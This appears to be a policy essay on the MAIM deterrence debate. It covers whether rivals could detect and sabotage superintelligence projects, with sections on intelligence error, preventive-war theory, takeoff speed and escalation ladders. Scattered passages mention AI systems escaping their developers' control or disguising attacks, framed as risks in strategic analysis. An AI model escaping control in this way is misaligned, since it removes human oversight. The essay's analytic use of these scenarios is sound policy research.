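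These studies estimate how large a hidden site could be, but not how long it would stay hidden. Secret nuclear sites offer a rough guide to how long that might be. Israel began building its reactor at Dimona around 1958, and the United States identified it by the end of 1960. Work at Iran's underground plant at Fordow began around 2006 or 2007, and Western leaders revealed it in September 2009, though their intelligence services had known about it for some time. Syria began building its reactor at al-Kibar around 2001. American analysts had found the building in satellite images by 2006 but didn't confirm that it was a reactor until 2007, with the help of photographs taken inside.

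So a state may need two to six years to identify a secret site, while Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. A hidden AI site could therefore be running before anyone recognised it. But a gigawatt campus uses far more electricity than the nuclear sites did, and it takes many people to build. Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, any of whom could have talked about it. Epoch AI concludes that a project of this size would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project.

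The leading AI companies also have little reason to hide their buildings, since no treaty limits them and they want customers and investors to know their capacity. A rival is more likely to worry about a visible site where it can't tell what work is being done.

### What are the computers doing?

Drone images of a site's heat can show that it is running, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both and produce heat either way. Outsiders often don't know which developer is using a site, either. Epoch AI notes that contracts between AI developers and the companies that rent them computers are often secret.

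Inspectors could see much more with the owner's consent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes security cameras in data centres and design checks for hidden rooms. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that an agreement could require known data centres to produce logs of how their computers had been used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, partly by installing special hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) observes that the concentration of compute would help, because fewer companies and governments would have to agree.

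None of this is available to a state deciding whether to attack an uncooperative rival. Even willing governments can disagree about how much checking is enough. In the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks argues that these numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not what the science of detection required. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

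### How capable are the models?

A developer may finish a model long before anyone outside can test it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. During those seven months, a satellite could not have distinguished GPT-4 from a failed experiment. Some models never become widely available. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) pointed out that China could not try Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

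The problem is central to Arnold's (2025) critique of MAIM, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Rivals can deter each other only if each can tell when the other is getting dangerously close to superintelligence. But Arnold thinks that chips and data centres may be poor measures of progress. A new algorithm, model design or better way of learning from data could matter just as much without requiring a new building.

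Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and the United States would act too late. Judging a rival's progress is harder if it comes in sudden jumps or if dozens of laboratories are working in different places.

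Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1, a model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior US officials said it had surprised them. But DeepSeek had published a technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, the month before, so the surprise is better evidence that governments were not paying attention than that DeepSeek had kept its progress secret. It still supports Arnold's point that counting chips is not enough.

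A building's size may reveal little about the AI project inside it, as a example with rough numbers illustrates. Suppose a rival knows a site's computing capacity to within 40 percent. It still does not know whether the developer is using a tenth of that capacity or nearly all of it for its main training run, a tenfold difference. A secret improvement in software could also double the value of each calculation. Better satellite images would narrow only the uncertainty about capacity, which is the smallest of the three.

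Governments have misjudged rivals in this way before. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

### Would a bid for superintelligence stand out?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, make a similar objection, adding that developers could conceal data centres or spread work between them. One of the originators of MAIM replied in a comment on the article that the project to look for is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which would probably take months and be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

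Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the same position. They expect states to learn what is happening inside projects through espionage. They argue that intelligence services would spy on the projects anyway, and that poor security at most laboratories makes this easier. If *America's Superintelligence Project* is right that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, China may already know a lot about them. The Soviet Union similarly learned about the American atomic bomb from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos.

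Someone inside a developer would probably notice a large automated research effort, but it is less clear that an outsider would. From outside, thousands of AIs running experiments would look much like thousands of AIs writing code for customers. A developer that needed the computers for research might raise its prices or limit customers' use, but it might also do that because demand was growing. If it stopped publishing research, it might only be protecting trade secrets.

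So the reply depends mainly on spies, and Arnold sees several problems with them. A state that expects to be spied on will tighten security and may spread false information to make its progress look slower. A spy who can see a rival's research can also steal it, so the rival can't easily tell whether the spy is there to check on the project or to copy it. He thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones, though outsiders can learn quite a lot from the models that Chinese companies release openly.

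Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility into each other's AI projects could lead states to escalate early or by mistake, but they say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence, not of MAIM in particular. That is fair, but poor visibility would also make MAIM less likely to work as a deterrent.

### How much does an alarm prove?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has started a dangerous project. Its intelligence service would raise an alarm in 80 percent of cases where there was such a project, and in 10 percent of cases where there was not. In 1,000 situations like this, 50 would involve a dangerous project and 950 would not. The service would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore

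40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30 percent

After the alarm, a dangerous project is about six times as likely as before, but the alarm is still probably false because dangerous projects are rare.

Now suppose a second, independent source has the same error rates. It would confirm 32 of the 40 correct alarms, but only 9.5 of the 95 false ones on average. After two alarms, the chance of a dangerous project is

32 / (32 + 9.5) ≈ 77 percent

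In practice, alarms are rarely independent. Two agencies may study the same satellite images, trust the same informant or share a mistaken idea of what a dangerous project looks like. A rival's deception could also fool both. Suppose the second source confirms 90 percent of the first source's correct alarms but also half of its false ones. After both alarms, the chance of a dangerous project would be only 43 percent, though leaders might think they had strong confirmation.

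Something like this happened before the Iraq War. American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that several sources supported the claim. Nearly all the information came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

Inspections can also produce false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that a failed technical check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray changing a bit or a software error. Inspectors who treat every failure as cheating will accuse innocent projects, but if they excuse failures too readily, cheats will pass off violations as faults.

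Finding no sign of a dangerous AI project is reassuring only if monitoring is reliable. If a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has such a project, and its monitoring would detect one 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If the rival hides its work well enough to cut the detection rate to 30 percent, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 4 percent. A frightened government might then attack even though it has detected nothing.

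### How uncertainty can lead to war

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, explains how secrecy can lead to war. A state may want to arm in order to become much stronger, and its rival can stop it with a preventive war, fought now to avoid facing a stronger enemy later. If the rival can see the decision to arm, the state doesn't arm, because it knows that would lead to an attack, and the rival has no reason to start a war. If the rival can't see the decision, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and reveal the result once it is too late to stop. The rival knows this, so it may attack without firm evidence.

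A simple version of the argument shows why some of these wars are mistakes. Suppose a country would have to spend 3 units on a secret AI project that would be worth 4 if it succeeded. A rival would lose 5 if the project succeeded. The rival can prevent this by attacking, which would lose it 1, but it can't see whether there is a project. An attack harms the country equally whether or not it has one.

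If the country never built such a project, the rival would never attack, so the country could safely build one. If it always built one, the rival would always attack, and building would be pointless. Neither pattern can last. The only stable result is for both sides to be unpredictable:

- The country builds with a probability of 20 percent. The rival then expects to lose 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit by waiting, exactly what an attack would cost.
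- The rival attacks with a probability of 25 percent. The country then expects to gain 0.75 × 4 = 3 units from building, exactly what the project costs.

Four out of five attacks would therefore hit a country that had no secret project. That share would rise to nine out of ten if the attacker lost only half a unit by attacking, because the country would then build only 10 percent of the time. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming.

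They illustrate the theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and the invaders found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. But the US government had decided that waiting for certainty was too dangerous. The case fits the theory but can't prove it, because American leaders also had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein.

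Debs and Monteiro's theory applies only partly to AI. An attack on data centres might only delay a project, which makes preventive war less attractive than in the example. Attacking a nuclear-armed state would also be far more dangerous than attacking Iraq. But a data centre has so many legitimate uses that a rival can watch every stage of construction and still not know whether its owner is "arming". More satellites would therefore not provide the kind of visibility that keeps the peace in the theory.

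### Secrecy as protection and as provocation

Secrecy protects a project because an attacker can't bomb a site it hasn't found, and has less reason to bomb one it thinks is doing ordinary commercial work. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would make it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced American AI was or where to strike. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules.

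The same secrecy could make a rival assume the worst. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a hidden and heavily protected race would lead to panic, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A hidden site would probably also alarm a rival that discovered it more than an open site of the same size would, because the concealment would look like evidence of bad intentions.

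How these effects balance depends partly on what the rival already suspects. Secrecy is safest when nobody is looking for a project, and becomes more dangerous once a rival believes that superintelligence is near and would arrive with little warning. At that point, a project with nothing to hide might be safer if it could prove this to the rival.

It is difficult for a developer to prove that a training run is harmless without giving away secrets. Logs used as evidence might also reveal how the developer trains its models, and inspectors could pass on the layout of a site to people planning to attack it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe methods intended to verify a training run while keeping its details private, but researchers have not finished developing them.

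## Would fast progress leave rivals too little time to act?

A rival that has correctly identified a dangerous project still needs time to stop it. It has to notice the first sign, check it, decide what to do, prepare and act, all within the warning time. Faster AI progress shortens the warning time but does little to help a cabinet decide or an air force prepare more quickly.

### A nine-month reaction

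Suppose the first reliable sign of a project appears when 36 months of work remain at today's pace, and interference stops working once that work is finished. A rival needs nine months to act: two to notice the sign, two to check it, two to agree on a response and three to prepare and carry it out. The last column of the table is for a rival that has planned ahead and needs only three months.

| Pace of AI progress | Months until the project finishes | Months to spare with a nine-month reaction | Months to spare with a three-month reaction |
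|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 36 | 27 | 33 |
| Three times as fast | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Ten times as fast | 3.6 | None (5.4 months too late) | 0.6 |

The nine-month reaction is too slow if progress is more than four times as fast as today, because the 36 months a rival would have at today's pace shrink to less than nine. The three-month reaction is fast enough up to twelve times today's pace. But some preparations are hard to shorten. Stuxnet took about two years, so a rival facing a very fast project could use only the weapons and secret access it already had.

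Progress could also speed up during the project, leaving a rival that detects it late with less time to act. If the first third of the work takes six months, the second third takes three and the last takes one and a half, the project finishes in 10.5 months. A rival that needs nine months to act has 1.5 months to spare if it detects the project at the start. If it detects the project after the first third, it has only 4.5 months left, half of what it needs. At today's steady pace, it would still have 24 months at that point.

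### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs, or transitions from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, so governments would have time to negotiate, create new institutions and try one kind of interference after another. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. It might be over before outsiders noticed anything unusual, and only measures already in place could affect it.

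In a moderate takeoff, which takes months or years, governments could respond but would have little time to study the problem or test their plans. Bostrom expected political turmoil as states and other groups tried to benefit from the change. He thought a slow takeoff unlikely.

Most of the current debate is about moderate takeoffs, but that category is too broad to settle whether a rival could act in time. It includes both a three-year project, which would leave ample time for a rival that needs nine months to react, and a three-month project, which would finish before that rival could act.

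### Estimates of the speed

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. That is equivalent to a million human researchers, but they assume AI development would speed up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of it into a year. They offer this as an illustration and don't estimate how likely it is.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimated how fast AI could progress in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Their model starts when AI can fully replace human AI researchers and assumes that the number of chips stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from better software. The result depends on how much the AI researchers speed up software progress at first, how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches physical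 limits. They gave each of these a range of values and ran the model many times. They put the chance of more than three years' worth of progress in under a year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years' worth at about 20 percent.

If the first reliable sign came just as such an explosion began, a rival that needed nine months to react would therefore probably have less than three months to spare. But the estimate of physical limits is especially speculative, since Davidson got it by interviewing people and having others review the answers. He later agreed with a commenter that the uncertainty is much wider than the model's, and that this makes very dramatic explosions more likely than in the published figures.

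Rivals could also have more time if they started responding earlier. *The AI explosion might never happen* reports an older estimate by Davidson of the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years, so even the low end is nearly ten months. But a rival could use that time only if it treated the 20 percent stage as a warning, and an AI system at that stage might look like an ordinary commercial product.

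Critics mostly doubt that a speed-up would last. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI models will become central to AI development, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding more computers and AI agents to a problem also adds waste and repetition. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the bottlenecks are structural and won't disappear just because model development gets faster. Only so much research can happen in parallel, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that such limits could delay explosive progress even after AI has automated research.

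These objections make a tenfold speed-up less likely, but a rival that needs nine months to react would already struggle to act in time if progress were four times as fast as today. A brief burst of progress could be enough to beat the rival.

### What developers had measured by late 2026

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI is already speeding up its work, but that no AI system can yet design and build its own successor and it is not inevitable that one will. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

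All three figures measure activity rather than progress. If a research project needs four weeks of programming and eight weeks of experiments, and AI makes the programming four times faster, the project takes nine weeks instead of twelve, a speed-up of a third. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, AI tools made experienced programmers slower, though they believed the tools had made them faster.

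Anthropic's own assessments had found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, though productivity gains could still have been large. Even a doubling would leave the rival in the worked example nine months to spare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that helps with research from a reliable process in which AI does most of the work of improving itself, and considers the second still uncertain.

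In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how close AI is to the point where progress would keep speeding up without more staff or chips. This could happen because better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better software. The loop speeds up only if the extra help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

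They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their data, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the score by about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that each doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of research effort to keep progress at the same speed. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

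The actual gain seems to be lower than 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made research four times more productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent, compounded. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a ninefold gain. The economists think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

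Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. The 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But staff time is only one part of research effort, so the true gain per point is probably below 9 percent.

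In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasts are similarly uncertain. In August 2025, METR's panel of experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and its superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI wouldn't guarantee that growth in effective compute tripled, because it might still have to wait for experiments.

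The evidence therefore doesn't show that by late 2026 AI progress had become too fast for rivals to react. But a government that needs two years to prepare can't rely on today's pace lasting that long.

A rival could also mistake a temporary speedup for runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much faster than others. If software already runs at 50 percent of its maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress then depends on other parts. A spy who saw only the first few months might report runaway progress just before it slowed.

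### The timing dilemma

An attack does the most damage before most of a project's chips exist, but that is also when there is the least evidence to justify it.

Some invented numbers show how the two effects pull against each other.

| Time left at today's pace | Chance that the project is dangerous, given the evidence | Delay from an attack | Delay multiplied by the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10 percent | 48 months | 4.8 months |
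| 12 months | 40 percent | 24 months | 9.6 months |
| 3 months | 90 percent | 6 months | 5.4 months |

By this measure, the middle date is best, although six out of ten attacks on that date would hit a harmless project. If the rival needed nine months to react, it would have to start preparing at least nine months before the strike, when its evidence was even weaker. If progress were three times as fast, the three dates would come eight months, four months and one month before the project finished. A rival that waited for the evidence available on any of those dates would be too late.

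A government can act faster if it prepares before deciding whether to attack. It can plan, gather information and get into a rival's networks, and still choose not to attack. But a rival that discovers these preparations may think an attack is coming and hide or protect its project.

Fear of losing the chance to act can also push people towards extreme measures. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. The United States did not launch them, and the Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons.

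### Why states wait

The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe examine a similar choice in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state can try to build nuclear weapons while another watches with imperfect information. Without a deal, the watching state attacks only once success seems imminent. It may be surprised by a finished bomb if the programme advances sooner than expected or if it learns of an advance too late. It may also attack a programme that wasn't close to success.

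A rival's time to act ends when the programme succeeds. Bas and Coe show in their mathematical appendix that war never occurs in their model once the weapons exist, because the rival prefers to offer terms that the newly armed state will accept.

A much simpler calculation shows why waiting can make sense. Let an attack cost the watcher 10 units and a successful programme cost it 100. The watcher can attack now or look again in a month. During that month the programme may succeed, with probability p, or collapse by itself, with probability q. If neither happens, the watcher attacks. Its expected loss from waiting is

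100p + 10(1 − p − q) = 10 + 90p − 10q

An attack now means a loss of 10, so waiting is better for the watcher as long as p, the programme's monthly chance of success, is less than q / 9, where q is its monthly chance of collapse. If q is 5 percent, waiting is better while p is below about 0.6 percent.

A nuclear programme that enriches uranium slowly may take years to reach the point where rivals have good reason to act. In a fast AI takeoff, a project's monthly chance of success could jump from almost nothing to 30 percent between two intelligence reports. A government could therefore have good reason to wait after the first report and be too late by the second.

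Bas and Coe find that, consistent with their theory, a programme's progress and what intelligence services believed about it explain the outcomes of most past confrontations between states seeking the bomb and possible attackers. This doesn't show that states would judge an AI project's progress equally well. A nuclear state can announce its success with a test explosion, but governments haven't agreed on what would count as success in AI.

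Bas and Coe's theory also predicts that better monitoring, or measures that delay a programme, may encourage states to start one. One possible reason is that a state can safely begin if it knows its rival can see that the programme is far from finished and will therefore wait. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, by contrast, a state doesn't arm if it knows its rival can see it doing so. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage among the measures that could backfire, and reports Bas and Coe's advice to judge each policy by its likely effect on every state that might want nuclear weapons.

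In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal when a programme has barely begun or seems close to success, rather than in between. A late deal depends on the threat of immediate attack and has to offer the arming state more. If that state expects a generous late offer, it will refuse an early one and continue its programme.

An AI developer's government might reason the same way, but in a fast takeoff the late stage could last only a few weeks. Setting up the means to verify a deal could take years, so a government that held out for better terms might have no time left to put any deal into effect.

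### If progress is gradual

If AI continues to improve at a steady pace, a project stays exposed for years, so rivals could take nine months to react and still have time to act. Slow methods such as export controls would also have time to work. The difficulty for rivals would be deciding when to attack, because each new model would be only a little better than the last and they could always find a reason to wait another month.

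The attacker might also gain very little. If a leader is six months ahead of its rival, an attack that delays the leader by ten months puts it four months behind. But if the leader retaliates with an equally damaging attack, it is six months ahead again, and both sides have lost ten months. The rival could have had the leader's present AI in six months by continuing its own work.

A small lead could still matter if a war happened to start before rivals caught up, and a leader with many more chips could run many more copies of an equally good model. But these are familiar kinds of military advantage, and states usually respond to them by building up their own forces.

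Rivals may act against a project even if its progress is gradual, because they may react to what they think it is trying to do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical American superintelligence project that keeps control of its AI but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

### From a finished model to usable power

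A finished superintelligence might not give its owner military dominance immediately. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between weapons that would let a state dominate its rivals but leave their nuclear deterrent intact, and weapons that would negate that deterrent. An AI-designed cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure belongs to the first group and might need little new equipment. A missile shield belongs to the second, and the state would have to build and test its interceptors and sensors.

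The early nuclear age suggests how much production can matter. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two the following month, but it had only about 50 by 1948. It could destroy cities long before it had enough bombs to be confident of defeating the Soviet Union.

If a missile shield took 18 months to build after a model was finished, a rival would still have 21.6 months (3.6 + 18) before its nuclear deterrent failed, even with the tenfold speed-up in the worked example. New factories and launch sites would also be easier to interpret than a data centre. But bombing the data centre might achieve little once the designs were complete, so the rival would have to attack the factories or the weapons instead.

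How long this extra period lasts depends partly on the kind of explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish an explosion driven by software alone from ones that also need better chips or more factories. Explosions that depend on industry might start more gradually but could later become very fast. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and one that involves the whole industrial chain to spread it across many. An explosion involving the whole chain would give rivals more warning, and perhaps control over something the leader needed.

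Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to expect a gap. AI might improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, but more slowly at messier practical work. Weapons development involves a lot of that practical work, including physical tests that take time however clever the designer is. A superintelligence might shorten the process by using existing factories or getting more out of simulations, but nobody knows by how much.

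Hacking is probably among the first abilities an AI project would gain, because it is mostly software and an attacker can often test quickly whether a method works. That ability could block some kinds of interference early. If a rival planned to sabotage the project through its computer networks, the new AI might discover the rival's access and shut it off. A rival with missiles and secure nuclear weapons could still threaten the project for as long as those weapons worked.

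## Does the threat of sabotage restrain AI projects?

Fear of sabotage might stop a government from trying to build superintelligence, in which case its rivals would not have to disable its AI project. This would be a form of deterrence, which means persuading someone not to act by making them expect that the action will fail or do them more harm than good. Hendrycks and colleagues named their version, MAIM, after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, even without a treaty.

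### The argument in four steps

1. A state with a large lead in AI could dominate its rivals, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Either would threaten the rivals' survival.
2. Rivals can see a project that is heading for such a lead, and can disable it.
3. The project's government knows this, and expects sabotage before the project is finished.
4. It therefore holds back, and its rivals hold back for the same reason.

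In a personal review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney puts rough probabilities on a similar argument, in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

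These are one analyst's guesses, and a reader who commented on the review estimated about 60 percent for the milder forms of sabotage. The first two numbers also imply a 42 percent chance of a delay of six months or more, whether or not the United States backs down. On these estimates, sabotage is a good deal more likely to slow a project than to make a government back down.

### The ladder, and how to keep it steady

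Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and physical attacks on the same targets. The most severe steps are large attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that starts with the milder steps gives its rival a chance to back down before the conflict reaches physical attacks.

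They also propose measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war:

- The two sides would explain their ladders to each other, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something bigger.
- They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They would accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only serves customers. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules.
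- They would agree not to fortify their data centres.

The last proposal copies the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a data centre would in any case take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and a rival could sabotage the site while it was being built.

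### Would a lead threaten rivals' survival?

The United States has been ahead of China in AI for years without dominating it. Wildeford and Delaney put the lead at about six months in 2025, and point out that China could narrow it by stealing models. They also think a state could protect enough of its nuclear forces to deter a more advanced rival. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, so that no single moment would give one country control over the rest.

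Hendrycks and Khoja reply that full automation of AI research could turn a short lead into a very large one. They add that leading AI companies are planning for this, and that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. This gives a government good reason to worry, but not necessarily to risk a war. Mazarr himself accepts that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, even if they are mistaken.

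### Seven differences from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. The replies in the table come from Hendrycks and Khoja and from two defenders of MAIM who commented on the article.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Objection to MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI improves gradually, so no single step demands a response | Fully automated AI research is a red line, and vague lines can deter too |
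| Visible attacks | A rival may not see a dangerous project | Security is poor at present, and inspections could help |
| Known attackers | AI could disguise who carried out an attack | A project has reason to fear sabotage whoever carries it out |
| Forces that survive a first strike | It is unclear whether a victim could still retaliate | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation that almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail | This is a fair concern, but today's projects are easy to disrupt |
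| Weapons that stay under control | An AI system might escape control | That danger gives rivals another reason to act |
| Both sides understand the rules | Few governments have heard of MAIM | Nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Several of the objections fail because they treat MAIM as a threat to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the attacker acts before the weapon exists. But while a state that threatens to retaliate only has to recognise an attack, one that threatens to act first has to recognise a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Arnold doubts that rivals could see enough to do so.

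### Where to draw the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests MAIM against a checklist from research on deterrence. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The essay requires a red line that a state must cross to reach what its rival fears. The rival must also be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly.

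A line drawn at fully automated AI research does badly on this test, because AI already helps with research and its share of the work grows a little with each model. A state could approach the line in steps so small that none seems worth a war, a tactic known as salami slicing. The line also comes very late, so a rival that hesitates may miss its chance to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect states to clarify their red lines through talks and early, mild attacks.

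Inspections would make a more precise line possible, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI's essay argues that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten a dangerous project it can't identify, so it would have to threaten ordinary data centres or other valuable targets to get the inspections, which looks much more like blackmail than self-defence.

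The essay would move the line back to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. Rivals could monitor both more easily, and would have more time to react. But the line would also block a lot of harmless and useful AI. It would mean giving up advanced AI development for a time, which is close to what MIRI wants but much more than Hendrycks and colleagues ask of governments.

### Would the threat make anyone stop?

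Even a believable threat of sabotage may not restrain a state. In an early critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argued that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it is about as badly off either way and might as well try.

Some invented numbers show how reliable sabotage would need to be. Suppose a state would gain 100 units from winning the race and has to spend 5 on the attempt. If sabotage stops it with probability s and costs it nothing more than the project, it can expect to gain

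100(1 − s) − 5

The attempt is worthwhile unless s is above 95 percent. If the attacker also does 20 units of damage to other things whenever it stops the project, the expected gain falls to 100(1 − s) − 5 − 20s, and the threshold falls to about 79 percent.

Sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable, since attacks on data centres mostly delay a project rather than end it. The threat of stopping the project would therefore be too weak on its own to deter a state that expected to gain so much. MIRI's essay concludes that MAIM would probably have to include wider punishment, which is more dangerous for both sides. It acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up sooner than this arithmetic suggests, because they would hate to lose a huge investment or start a crisis.

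Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less alarming methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for automated research. They doubt that a state would carry on at all costs against such a strong response. Still, the claim that MAIM can be useful without stopping a state is more modest than the original, because a project that slows down or changes its methods has not stopped.

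### Could the attack itself be deterred?

The biggest disagreement is over whether a rival would dare to carry out the threat. China may be able to destroy an American data centre, but the United States could retaliate, and the war might become nuclear. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be a far more serious provocation than a cyberattack.

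An attack makes sense for a rival only if it removes more danger than it creates. Suppose the rival thinks a project has a 30 percent chance of leading to the rival being dominated, and that an attack would cut this to 20 percent. If domination would be half as bad as nuclear war, the attack is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 5 percentage points, half the 10-point reduction in the chance of domination.

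Under these assumptions, a government can keep an almost defenceless project fairly safe, without burying it, by persuading the rival that an attack carries more than a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could do this by committing in advance to massive retaliation. One of the defenders who commented on their article calls such a threat "effective hardening" and considers it plausible, though destabilising.

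The power grid example therefore supports the critics at least as much as it supports Hendrycks and Khoja. It suggests that vague threats can deter, but those threats deter attacks on American infrastructure, which would include most large data centres.

A desperate rival would accept more risk. If it were 90 percent sure that it was about to be dominated, thought an attack would cut that probability to 30 percent, and regarded domination as no better than nuclear war, it would accept up to a 60 percentage point increase in the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues have this kind of rival in mind. To be that sure, a government would need far better evidence about another country's project than states usually have.

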